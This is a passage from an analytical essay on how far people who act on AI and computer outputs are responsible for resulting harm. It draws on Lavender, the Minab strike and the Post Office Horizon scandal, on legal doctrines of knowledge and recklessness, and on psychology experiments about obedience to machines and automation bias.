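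If a program that sorts people into categories is right 95% of the time, one in twenty of its outputs is false even when it works as its makers intended. Mistake of fact, a marginal defence in the history of superior orders, should therefore be the usual one for operators. But operators also have a problem that the pilot, who had no reason to suspect his order, did not have. If they know the program's error rate, they know that some of its outputs are wrong, but not which ones.

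### When grave crimes look like duties

The contrast between orders and outputs assumes that people can recognise a criminal order. Smeulers (2019), in *Why Serious International Crimes Might Not Seem 'Manifestly Unlawful' to Low-level Perpetrators*, doubts this, arguing that many low-ranking perpetrators who followed orders seem to have believed they were doing the right thing. She therefore questions why Article 33 treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, but accepts that some orders to commit war crimes may not be.

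Vallini draws on her work to explain how guidance orders persuade people. People can also get used to acts that at first disgusted them, and propaganda portrays the victims as a threat.

Perpetrators have a motive to exaggerate their sincerity, and some of the soldiers at My Lai refused to shoot. Still, some of the others were probably sincere. Smeulers gives a good reason not to assume that a crime looks the same to a frightened recruit as to a judge years later.

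Even so, Arendt's perpetrators differ from an operator whose system has wrongly flagged someone. A man who believes that he ought to shoot prisoners still knows that they are prisoners. If Arendt was right that anyone can think, he could in principle correct his mistake by thinking about what he is doing. The benefits officer cannot discover by thinking alone that the program has confused the claimant with her sister. To find that out, the officer needs information that may be in another office's files.

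### Lavender

The best-known dispute about what operators could see concerns Israel's war in Gaza. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed around 1,200 people, the Israeli army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, including junior members it had not routinely tracked before. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, describes the program the army used to find them.

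According to these officers, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on their resemblance to known militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found that 90% were correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. At its peak, the program marked about 37,000 people. Superiors asked officers to treat a mark essentially as an order and did not require them to examine the intelligence behind it.

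A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and approved dozens a day. Because the armed groups have no women in their military wings, he checked only that the target was a man, which he could tell from the voice. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this account. In a statement to the *Guardian*, it said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF's directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

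Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the army's records. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem, because the army mostly describes its rules while the officers describe what they did. The army's denial is least convincing about prediction. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described a tool that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants, with a threshold for treating them as targets. He also stressed that people make the final decisions.

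### How many people an error rate puts at risk

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and 10% of the marks were wrong, it wrongly marked 3,700 people. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, argued that the problem would remain even if the reported figures were ten times too high.

| People marked | Wrongly marked if 1% are errors | Wrongly marked if 10% are errors |
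|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | 37 | 370 |
| 37,000 | 370 | 3,700 |

The reported rate is uncertain. If the sample that staff checked by hand contained 300 names, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere between about 6.6% and 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The rate probably also rose when officers lowered the score needed to make someone a target, because people with lower scores are less like known militants. B. said officers did this on days when they ran short of targets.

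B. could not tell which of his approvals were mistakes. Suppose that a list of 100 names includes ten people marked by mistake, two of them women. Checking for women removes those two and leaves 98 names with eight mistakes, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 8%. The remaining eight are men, so they pass the check just as the real militants do. According to B., the program's most common mistake arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, which a check for a man's voice would not catch.

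These mistakes were still easier to discover than the one made by Vallini's pilot, who could not see the civilians. An analyst who examined the raw intelligence might have noticed that a phone had changed hands. Checking 37,000 names for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in 39 days. That is a long delay in a war, and ten minutes might not be enough, but the army could also have marked fewer people.

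B. said that he had more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right about the soldier, but it would be fairer to compare the mechanism with an analyst who had time to read the file.

Mistakes about who was a militant also don't explain many of the deaths. The officers said that the army usually attacked its targets at home, at night, with their families present. Two of them said that in the first weeks it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, though the army denies making such assessments by category. If the officers are right, whoever approved a strike on a family home knew that it would probably kill people who were not targets, and could ask without better data whether 15 civilian deaths were too many for one junior militant.

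### When accepting a risk of error is enough for guilt

According to the magazine, the officers knew that about one mark in ten was wrong. They therefore knowingly took a risk each time they approved one, unlike a pilot who never doubts his order. Whether this makes them guilty of attacking civilians depends partly on the court.

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough when it tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. Recklessness is generally not enough under the Rome Statute, which requires that a person mean to cause the result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A one-in-ten chance that a target is not a militant does not seem to satisfy that test, because the officer expects each target to be one.

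If B. approved 50 names in a day and each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 50 were right was about 0.5% (0.9^50). He could be almost certain that he had approved at least one mistake, and should have expected about five. A prosecutor might therefore argue that he knew that, in the ordinary course of events, he was sending bombs to the homes of people who were not militants.

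This argument would also apply to a careful gunner who fires thousands of shells in a long campaign. He can be almost certain that one will go astray and kill a civilian, but no one thinks that this alone makes him a murderer. Courts try particular attacks, and in each one B. could say that he believed the target was probably a militant. That would give him a strong defence under the Rome Statute's test.

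He would have a weaker defence under a recklessness test, which depends on whether the risk was reasonable to take. A 10% risk may be acceptable when an enemy is about to fire and there is no time for another check. It is much harder to defend when the target is at home asleep, a longer check is possible, and a mistake would kill the wrong family.

The people who approved the general use of the lists have a weaker excuse than B. They were deciding about thousands of names at once and had the sample results, so they could predict the number of mistakes quite well. They might still say that they intended to kill only militants, but they cannot claim to have been misled about the facts, since the only thing they did not know was which names were wrong.

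### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike killed people at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Independent investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, accepted that the Pentagon's own inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

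In the Iran war, American forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform powered by the software company Palantir, to combine intelligence and help produce targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month. The first day's total averages about one target every 86 seconds, though each review could have taken longer because several people can work at once and planners presumably prepared many strikes in advance. But Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence.

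The Pentagon has not published its findings, but *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises what officials familiar with them told Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound. The school had its own entrance, a playground and sports markings, some of which had been visible for years. At least some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody had recorded them in the main database used for targeting. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

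On this account, the original mistake was that people had failed to correct an old record. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that person may have done little more than agree with a false record. Blame depends on what the person had on the screen. If it showed only the words "Revolutionary Guards" and a set of coordinates, they were in much the same position as Vallini's pilot, but if it showed a recent image with a playground in it, they had a reason to stop.

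A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators thought American forces had acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply to an individual. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

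Analysts had noticed the playground, so the armed forces as a whole had the information that would have saved the school. The person who approved the strike may not have had it, which makes prosecution difficult, since an individual is not guilty because of what a colleague knew. The failure to pass on the correction may be a grave fault in the organisation without being a war crime by any individual.

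Organisations made fatal mistakes of this kind before they had AI. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but the crew misread the output and thought it was descending to attack. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up this error if it simply copies what armies already do.

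A tool could also help operators challenge such assumptions, for example by comparing each database entry with a recent satellite image. If such a check had flagged the playground, the operator could have seen the mistake at Minab within seconds. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

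### Horizon

People at the British Post Office had more time. From 1999 it installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of them, had to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The Post Office brought about 700 of these prosecutions itself, or nearly one a week.

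Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had argued that the shortfall might have come from Horizon, and a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in April 2021, along with 38 others. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

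An investigator who looked at a single shortfall on the screen could not tell whether it came from theft, a clerk's error or a bug. A Horizon figure resembled a Lavender mark in this respect. But the Post Office could have asked Fujitsu for a branch's detailed transaction records and looked for the cause, and in many cases it did not. It also received the same complaint from branches all over the country, and the sudden rise in apparent theft among people with clean records should have made somebody suspicious.

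A junior investigator whose managers insisted that Horizon was reliable had some excuse for trusting it, at least in an early case, but the lawyers and executives had far less. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that the Fujitsu engineer had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office kept defending the system until a High Court judge found in December 2019 that the version in use for its first decade had not been remotely robust. In July 2025 the public inquiry into the scandal concluded that some senior and more junior employees had known, or at least should have known, that this version could make errors.

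### The presumption that computers work

English law made it harder for defendants to expose these errors. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who wanted to use a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that section on the advice of the Law Commission. The courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

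The presumption that a computer was working properly is sensible, because without it a driver caught speeding could make the prosecution prove that every clock and sensor worked, even if nobody had any reason to doubt them. It is also rebuttable, so if the defence produces evidence of a fault, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable.

The presumption that a computer was reliable works badly for a system like Horizon. A large program always contains some bugs and can perform well for months between failures, so a court needs to know whether a bug could have produced the particular figure in question, not just whether the computer was "working". The presumption required the subpostmaster to raise the doubt, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence, and Misra could hardly point to a fault in code she had never seen.

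The presumption was still the law in England and Wales when the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reforming it in January 2025. It only determines who must raise an issue at trial, so it does not entitle an investigator to stop investigating or give a benefits officer a reason to believe that a flag is correct.

### Wilful ignorance

The law may treat someone as having known a fact if he avoided the evidence so that he could say "I didn't know". English courts can infer knowledge when a defendant suspected the truth and deliberately did not ask because he did not want his suspicion confirmed. The US Supreme Court set out a similar test in 2011. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

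This doctrine would apply to fewer operators than critics might hope. An officer who never opens the file because 200 others are waiting is careless at worst. Knowing that 10% of all flags are wrong is also different from believing that a particular flag is probably wrong. B. seems to fall outside the American test for most of his approvals, because he thought each target was probably a militant.

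The doctrine fits better when a person has a specific reason for doubt. Suppose a claimant tells the benefits officer that she has never worked for the employer named in the flag, and offers to send her bank statements. The officer suspects that she is right but chooses not to find out, and tells her not to send them because a reply would mean reopening the case. A Post Office executive who read Clarke's advice and then avoided asking which convictions depended on the engineer would be in the same position.

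Wilful ignorance is hard to prove, because a person can avoid knowledge without leaving any record of deciding to. Organisations can also arrange in advance for their staff not to know. If a manager designs the screen so that officers never see the claimant's reply, the officers are honestly ignorant, and any wilful ignorance is the manager's.

### A duty to disobey autonomous systems

Soldiers also work under the presumption that their superiors' orders are lawful. In *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, Walker-Munro asks what happens to this presumption when an order relies on a military system that uses AI. He starts from Australia's Defence Force Discipline Act 1982, which protects a member of the armed forces who obeys an unlawful order without realising it is unlawful, as long as nobody could reasonably expect them to realise it.

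Walker-Munro argues that a duty to disobey requires soldiers to be aware that they might receive an unlawful order and to be willing to ask whether an order is lawful. When an order depends on an AI system, he thinks they must also be able to take reasonable steps to validate the system's output before the order is issued, for instance with surveillance from the ground, an aircraft or a satellite. When there is no attack and they have more time, they should verify the output as far as possible.

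This is mainly a duty to check, because a duty to disobey is only useful once someone has checked and found something wrong. A soldier who cannot check orders has no particular reason to refuse one rather than another.

Under the Australian test, a soldier is liable only for what he could reasonably have known, so an army that gives him less time and less information also gives him a better defence. The remedy is to put the duty on the people who decide how much he will see. Walker-Munro partly does this by requiring commanders to make sure that an order involving such a system has been sufficiently verified before they issue it.

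He compares trust in these systems to a passenger's trust in an autopilot, which people rely on because it works, even if they do not understand it. But he warns that past reliability does not guarantee future performance. The two cases may differ in how people discover failures. When an autopilot fails, the crew usually notices and investigators look for the cause. Lewis points out that an army that does not assess the effects of its air strikes cannot say whether its tools are making things better or worse. A system can therefore gain a reputation for accuracy because nobody has counted the people it wrongly marked.

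### Ninety seconds to decide

The article in The Cove describes what such a check might involve. At 2.47 in the morning, an Australian commander receives a recommended target from an ally's AI model, with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, including 30 seconds for the legal officer's advice. The commander improvises some questions and approves the strike. It goes well, and the commander thinks about it for six months.

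Australia's defence department published an AI policy in March 2026 that requires lawful use, adherence to the department's values and proportionate controls. According to The Cove, neither the policy nor published doctrine specifies what standard this commander must meet. Australia's allies have standards, but only in general terms. For example, the United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase seems likely to help someone with a minute and a half to decide.

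If the score of 0.94 is accurate, six of every 100 such recommendations are wrong, and no one can tell from the score whether this is one of them. The Cove suggests that the legal officer should first ask whether the evidence identifies a lawful target "independent of the AI". This is the right question, but 90 seconds is too short to find the answer. In the scenario, the ally's intelligence staff had spent 16 hours building a picture of the target, so a useful standard would specify what they must check in that time and what they must show the commander, including anything that counts against the recommendation.

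The Cove also reminds commanders that they can say no. A commander who cannot get that evidence would often be right to refuse, unless waiting would endanger others.

### Telling a brilliant recommendation from a mistaken one

Sometimes a recommendation looks wrong to the operator because it is better than anything they would have thought of. Simpson, in *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, calls this "unpredictable brilliance".

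His example is the 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game shocked the experts. The program had estimated that a human would play it one time in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional player judging the match, said that people never play such a move because it is bad. He later called it very special because it connected all the stones already on the board. Many commentators now think the move won AlphaGo the game.

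Simpson imagines a military system that recommends sending a tank into a town, where infantry hiding in buildings could easily destroy it. The recommendation may be based on good evidence that there is no enemy infantry and that the tank can reach a vital bridge in time. It may also be a mistake, which the commander might not discover until the crew is dead.

Simpson concludes that the commander should not bear the blame if she follows the recommendation and it turns out badly, provided she used the system within the guidance she was given. All she has to go on is the system's general reliability, and judging that was the job of those who tested and approved it. He extends this to unsurprising recommendations, which he thinks cannot earn her blame or praise either.

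His argument is persuasive about strategy, but a commander may have better evidence than the system's overall reliability. Suppose a system has made 1,000 recommendations in tests. Experienced officers thought 900 of them looked sensible, and all 900 were right. The other 100 looked strange, and only 40 of them were right. The system is 94% reliable overall, but a strange recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right. An army that keeps only the overall figure will give its commander too much confidence in strange recommendations, which are the ones she most needs help judging.

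If the figures were reversed and 90 of the 100 strange recommendations had been right, she would have good reason to follow the next one, even if she could not understand it. Go programs can build such a record by playing millions of games against themselves. Armies can run exercises, but Simpson notes that they are not fighting the actual enemy, who will adapt. Such a record will therefore always be less reliable in war than in Go.

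A commander can also check the facts behind a plan whose logic she cannot follow. She may be unable to tell whether sending the tank is a brilliant move, but she can ask a drone operator whether there is infantry in the buildings. This applies even more strongly to target recommendations, because whether a building is a school or a military headquarters does not depend on strategy. A commander who sees a playground in the image should not assume that the system is right for some reason she has missed.

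## Whether people defer to machines as they obey people

People who can see that something is wrong do not always stop. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments at Yale University in which volunteers gave a man what they believed were electric shocks. Most of them continued after hearing him shout to be let out, while a scientist told them to go on. These experiments are the best-known evidence about obedience. The comparison between orders and outputs would be much stronger if people obeyed a machine as readily as they obeyed Milgram's scientist.

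Researchers have tested whether people will hurt someone because a machine tells them to, whether they accept a machine's advice, and whether they feel less responsible when a machine is involved. The answers to these three questions can differ. For example, a benefits officer might accept every flag because the program is usually right, and still feel fully responsible for stopping a claimant's payment.

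### Milgram's experiments

Milgram's volunteers thought they were taking part in a study of punishment and learning. Each played a "teacher" who had to shock another man, the "learner", whenever the learner made a mistake in a word task. The shock machine had 30 switches, rising from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The learner was working with Milgram and received no shocks, but in most versions the teacher could hear him protesting in the next room. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four set phrases to use in turn, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must continue."

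Psychiatrists predicted that only about one person in 1,000 would go all the way to 450 volts in Milgram's obedience experiment, as Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) recount in *Shock Treatment*. In the version Milgram later treated as standard, in which the learner said his heart was bothering him, 26 of 40 people did.

That 65% comes from one of 23 versions. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. (This Haslam is Nick; the co-author of *Shock Treatment* is Alexander.) Overall, 323 people, or 43.6%, went to the end, but the rate varied enormously:

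| Version | Went to 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Another person presses the switch while the volunteer reads out the words | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Learner shouts from the next room (original baseline) | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached by phone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
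| Two experimenters disagree about going on | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two other teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

A statistical analysis that pooled all the versions found eight factors that changed the rate. Seven are visible in the table: who pressed the switch, how near the learner was, whether the teacher knew him, whether the experimenter was present, whether experimenters agreed, whether other teachers refused, and whether anyone told the teacher to raise the voltage. Oddly, people also seemed to obey slightly more when a fellow volunteer was in charge instead of a scientist, but Nick Haslam and colleagues suspect this eighth effect is a statistical artefact.

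A claimant who is only a name on a screen is at least as remote from the benefits officer as the learner behind the wall was from the teacher. If the program stops payments at midnight unless the officer steps in, the officer also leaves the harmful act to something else, somewhat as 37 of 40 volunteers left it to another person. But a program is not physically present as the experimenter was, and Milgram's volunteers were much less obedient once the experimenter had left. In a Polish experiment with 40 people in each of four groups, Doliński and colleagues (2024) likewise found that the experimenter's presence increased obedience and the learner's presence reduced it.

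Milgram's percentages are a poor guide to how many people would obey elsewhere. Recordings show that his experimenter often went beyond the script, and many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real. The differences between versions of the experiment are more informative, although participants may have found some versions harder to believe than others.

### Why the volunteers went on

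Milgram thought that people who accept an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they concentrate so hard on carrying out instructions that they lose sight of what they are doing to someone else. He acknowledged the influence of Arendt's account of Eichmann. Writers who see thoughtlessness in algorithmic bureaucracy describe something similar.

Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think the volunteers were paying attention throughout. In their account, called engaged followership, people went on if they identified with the scientist and the purpose of his study, and stopped if they identified with the learner. Their best evidence is the last of the experimenter's four phrases, "You have no other choice." It is the only one that is plainly an order, and nearly everyone who heard it refused to go on. They had already resisted three times by then, which might explain the refusals, but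 a later experiment gave different people different phrases and the order was still the least effective.

In *Shock Treatment*, Alexander Haslam and colleagues restaged five versions of Milgram's experiment with 14 professional actors, who played characters they had developed and did not know what the study would involve. Those who identified more with the experimenter gave stronger shocks. This is weak support, because the sample was small and the participants were acting.

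In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar tested obedience with real shocks instead of a pretend victim. Her 180 volunteers worked in pairs, taking turns to give and receive mildly painful shocks to the hand. Over headphones, the experimenter's recorded voice gave the person at the button 64 orders to deliver a shock. Half of the volunteers had heard a scientific cover story that explained the orders, and half had heard no reason. Those given a reason refused 20.4% of the orders on average, compared with 43.3% for those given none.

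Giving people a purpose made them more willing to hurt their partner, which fits engaged followership. But people who identified more with the experimenter were no more obedient. Caspar also asked 70 people who had complied why they did so. Helping science and respect for authority each came up 31 times, so each theory may be right about some people.

If reasons move people more than bare commands do, the difference between an order and a machine's output matters less in psychology than in philosophy. A machine's output has no right to be obeyed, but Milgram's volunteers mostly ignored the experimenter when he claimed that right. An officer who believes in catching fraud may act on a system's fraud flag for much the same reason that a volunteer who believed in science pressed the next switch. This explanation is closer to Arendt's claim that obedience is really support than to her picture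 of Eichmann as a man who did not think.

### Taking instructions from a robot

In *Obedience to robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), psychologists at SWPS University in Poland, replaced Milgram's scientist with a robot. Twenty people took instructions from a humanoid robot and 20 from a professor. To protect the participants, the experiment stopped at the tenth button, or 150 volts. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the other four refused at the seventh, eighth or ninth button.

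Identical results from groups this small do not show that robots and professors have equal authority. When 18 of 20 people obey, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so the experiment could easily have missed a large difference. The 150-volt limit is also a problem, because Milgram's volunteers were most likely to stop at that point.

It is also unclear whom the participants were obeying. A university had invited them and its staff had put the robot in charge, so they may have trusted the psychologists who set it up. It is similarly unclear whom a soldier is obeying when he follows a targeting system because his commander told him to.

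In tests with dull tasks, people have obeyed a robot less than a human. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (2025), Maj, Grzyb, Doliński and Franjo asked people to change the extensions of computer files. When someone paused for more than ten seconds, a robot called Pepper or a human experimenter urged them to go on. The researchers counted 63% of people as obedient to the robot and 75% as obedient to the human. People under the robot also worked more slowly, taking an average of 82 seconds per file against 23 under the human, and changed 224 files instead of 355, according to SWPS University.

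Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) found a larger gap in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*. Volunteers searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles until they asked to stop, and then a coach pressed them to keep practising. Civilians went on for an average of 21.5 minutes with a human coach, but for less than ten with a robot. The result was similar in a second group, from an organisation with a strict chain of command. The first study had only ten people in each condition. Whether the robot looked human or like a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner made little difference, which suggests that a program without a face might be obeyed about as much.

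Renaming files harms no one, so the experiments that used this task measure how long people will put up with boredom. The Polish shock experiment, which had 40 participants, is the only one of the three in which a machine told people to harm someone, so it is the closest laboratory parallel to superior orders. The evidence supports the modest claim that people will follow a machine's instructions if an institution they trust has put it in charge, though often less readily than they would follow a person's.

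### Accepting a machine's advice

Most operators receive a recommendation rather than a command. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it as much as the evidence warrants. Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) measured how much people defer to advice from an AI and from a human. The participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the person could keep their first choice or switch.

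Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the gap, but the groups differed in other ways. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In practice rounds, the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, while the cadets identified 77%, so the public had more reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but a comparison of two existing groups cannot show that training caused the gap.

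The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which would make aversion far more common than bias. That figure is probably inflated, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already right and the person had nothing to switch to. The 702 members of the public judged ten aircraft each, an AI advised on about 45% of these, and half were easy, which gives roughly 1,580 rounds, close to the paper's total of 1,592.

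People switched about as often after advice from an AI as after advice from a human analyst. The rates were 12.1% and 11.1% of cases for the public, and 6.5% and 6.1% for the cadets. The cadets did respond to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They switched in 8.5% of cases if they read that it had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% if they read that it was still being tested. This response looks more like trusting an expert than obeying a superior.

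The experiment could test for errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong output, but not errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. It therefore provides little evidence about how an officer behaves when a program stops payments unless somebody intervenes.

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), who work at the Russian bank Sberbank, tested advice on moral questions rather than factual ones like those about aircraft. They gave 165 people 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without any influence. Others answered on a video call after hearing several people, all secretly working with the researchers, give the same answer. The rest heard a synthetic voice they believed was an AI's, which gave some of them only an answer and others an answer with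 a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In most of the dilemmas, the answers participants heard went against what the control group thought right.

The researchers report that the AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the human group did, and that the AI without reasons swayed them less. The size of the effect is hard to judge. The researchers score people by their distance from a set of "predicted" answers, which they say came from the control group, yet they treat closeness to those answers as conformity. If the predicted answers did come from the control group, closeness to them should indicate less conformity.

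A simpler measure, which does not depend on this score, compares the answers participants gave aloud with those they wrote on a private form. Among participants who faced the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with only 2.6% among those who faced the AI that gave reasons. People agreed with the group aloud while keeping their own opinion, but they did not feel the same need to please a machine. One participant who had heard the AI's answers without reasons said that a crowd might judge them, but asked what an AI was going to do to them.

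In Vallini's terms, the group coerced people, while the AI guided them, if it influenced them at all. This makes the operator's position worse in one respect, because someone who privately disagrees with an order can still refuse it later or report it, while someone persuaded by a machine no longer disagrees.

### Feeling less responsible

*Obedience induces agentic shifts* (2024) explains that people who have just hurt somebody may deny feeling responsible to avoid blame, so asking them directly is unreliable. Caspar and others therefore use an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's actions. A person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People who feel that they caused the tone tend to judge the delay shorter.

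In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) used this measure in two experiments in which people harmed a partner, either freely or on orders. Those acting on orders judged the delay to be longer, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) found that commanders also had a weaker sense of agency when somebody else carried out the act. The agency lost by people who follow orders apparently does not pass to those who give them, so a chain of command can leave everyone in it with a reduced sense of agency.

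This is evidence that "I was only following orders" can be a sincere report of how the act felt, but not that the person was unable to refuse. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021) found that some people kept more of their sense of agency under orders than others did. In Caspar's study of disobedience, people who felt more responsible also refused more often. The correlation was modest, at about 0.3, and she asked them how responsible they felt afterwards, so refusing may have made them feel responsible instead of the other way round.

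These experiments concern human orders. *Don't blame me*, by Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), tested how responsible people feel when they supervise a machine. 274 people watched videos of a self-flying delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times, and each time they had seven seconds to choose what it should do. An AI blocked any of the six possible actions that it rated unsafe, leaving some people with all six and others with four, two or one. Everyone could also reject all the actions. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

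People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the rest, but they did not hold the drone's developer more responsible. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. People with one action also made the best decisions, because until the last round the AI always left the right action available.

The drone was simulated and the supervisors were amateurs, but the experiment closely resembles the version of the benefits program that prepares a decision for the officer to approve. An officer who can only approve or decline is likely to feel less responsible, and may be right to, since declining does nothing to solve the problem. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. A manager could exploit the other result by adding a second option that is never the right one. The officer might then feel responsible for the outcome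 without gaining any real control over it, and so become an even more effective moral crumple zone.

### When the machine takes the orders

In some of the experiments most often cited in this debate, the person instructs the machine. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) had volunteers send instructions to an "agent" that gave a third person real shocks. The volunteers sometimes decided for themselves whether to order a shock for a small payment, and at other times passed on the experimenter's order. The agent was either another person or a simple mechanical device.

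The researchers expected people who passed on an order to feel less agency than those who decided. They found no difference, whether a person or a robot carried out the act. In a brain-scanning experiment, areas linked to empathy were equally active in both roles, but less active than in people from an earlier study who had pressed the shock button themselves. Only 23 of the 40 people recruited for the scans provided usable data. The researchers excluded 12 because they had given too few shocks, so the result describes people who were fairly willing to give them.

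These findings matter for a commander who sends a drone, or for Scharf and Bazzy's idea of software as a digital subordinate. They have little bearing on an operator who claims to have followed a machine, because nobody in the experiment took orders from the robot.

The same goes for a much larger set of experiments on cheating, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so anyone could earn more by lying. When 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it, honesty depended on how they gave their instructions:

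| How the rolls were reported | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| The person reported them | 95% |
| The person told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| The person chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| The person set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

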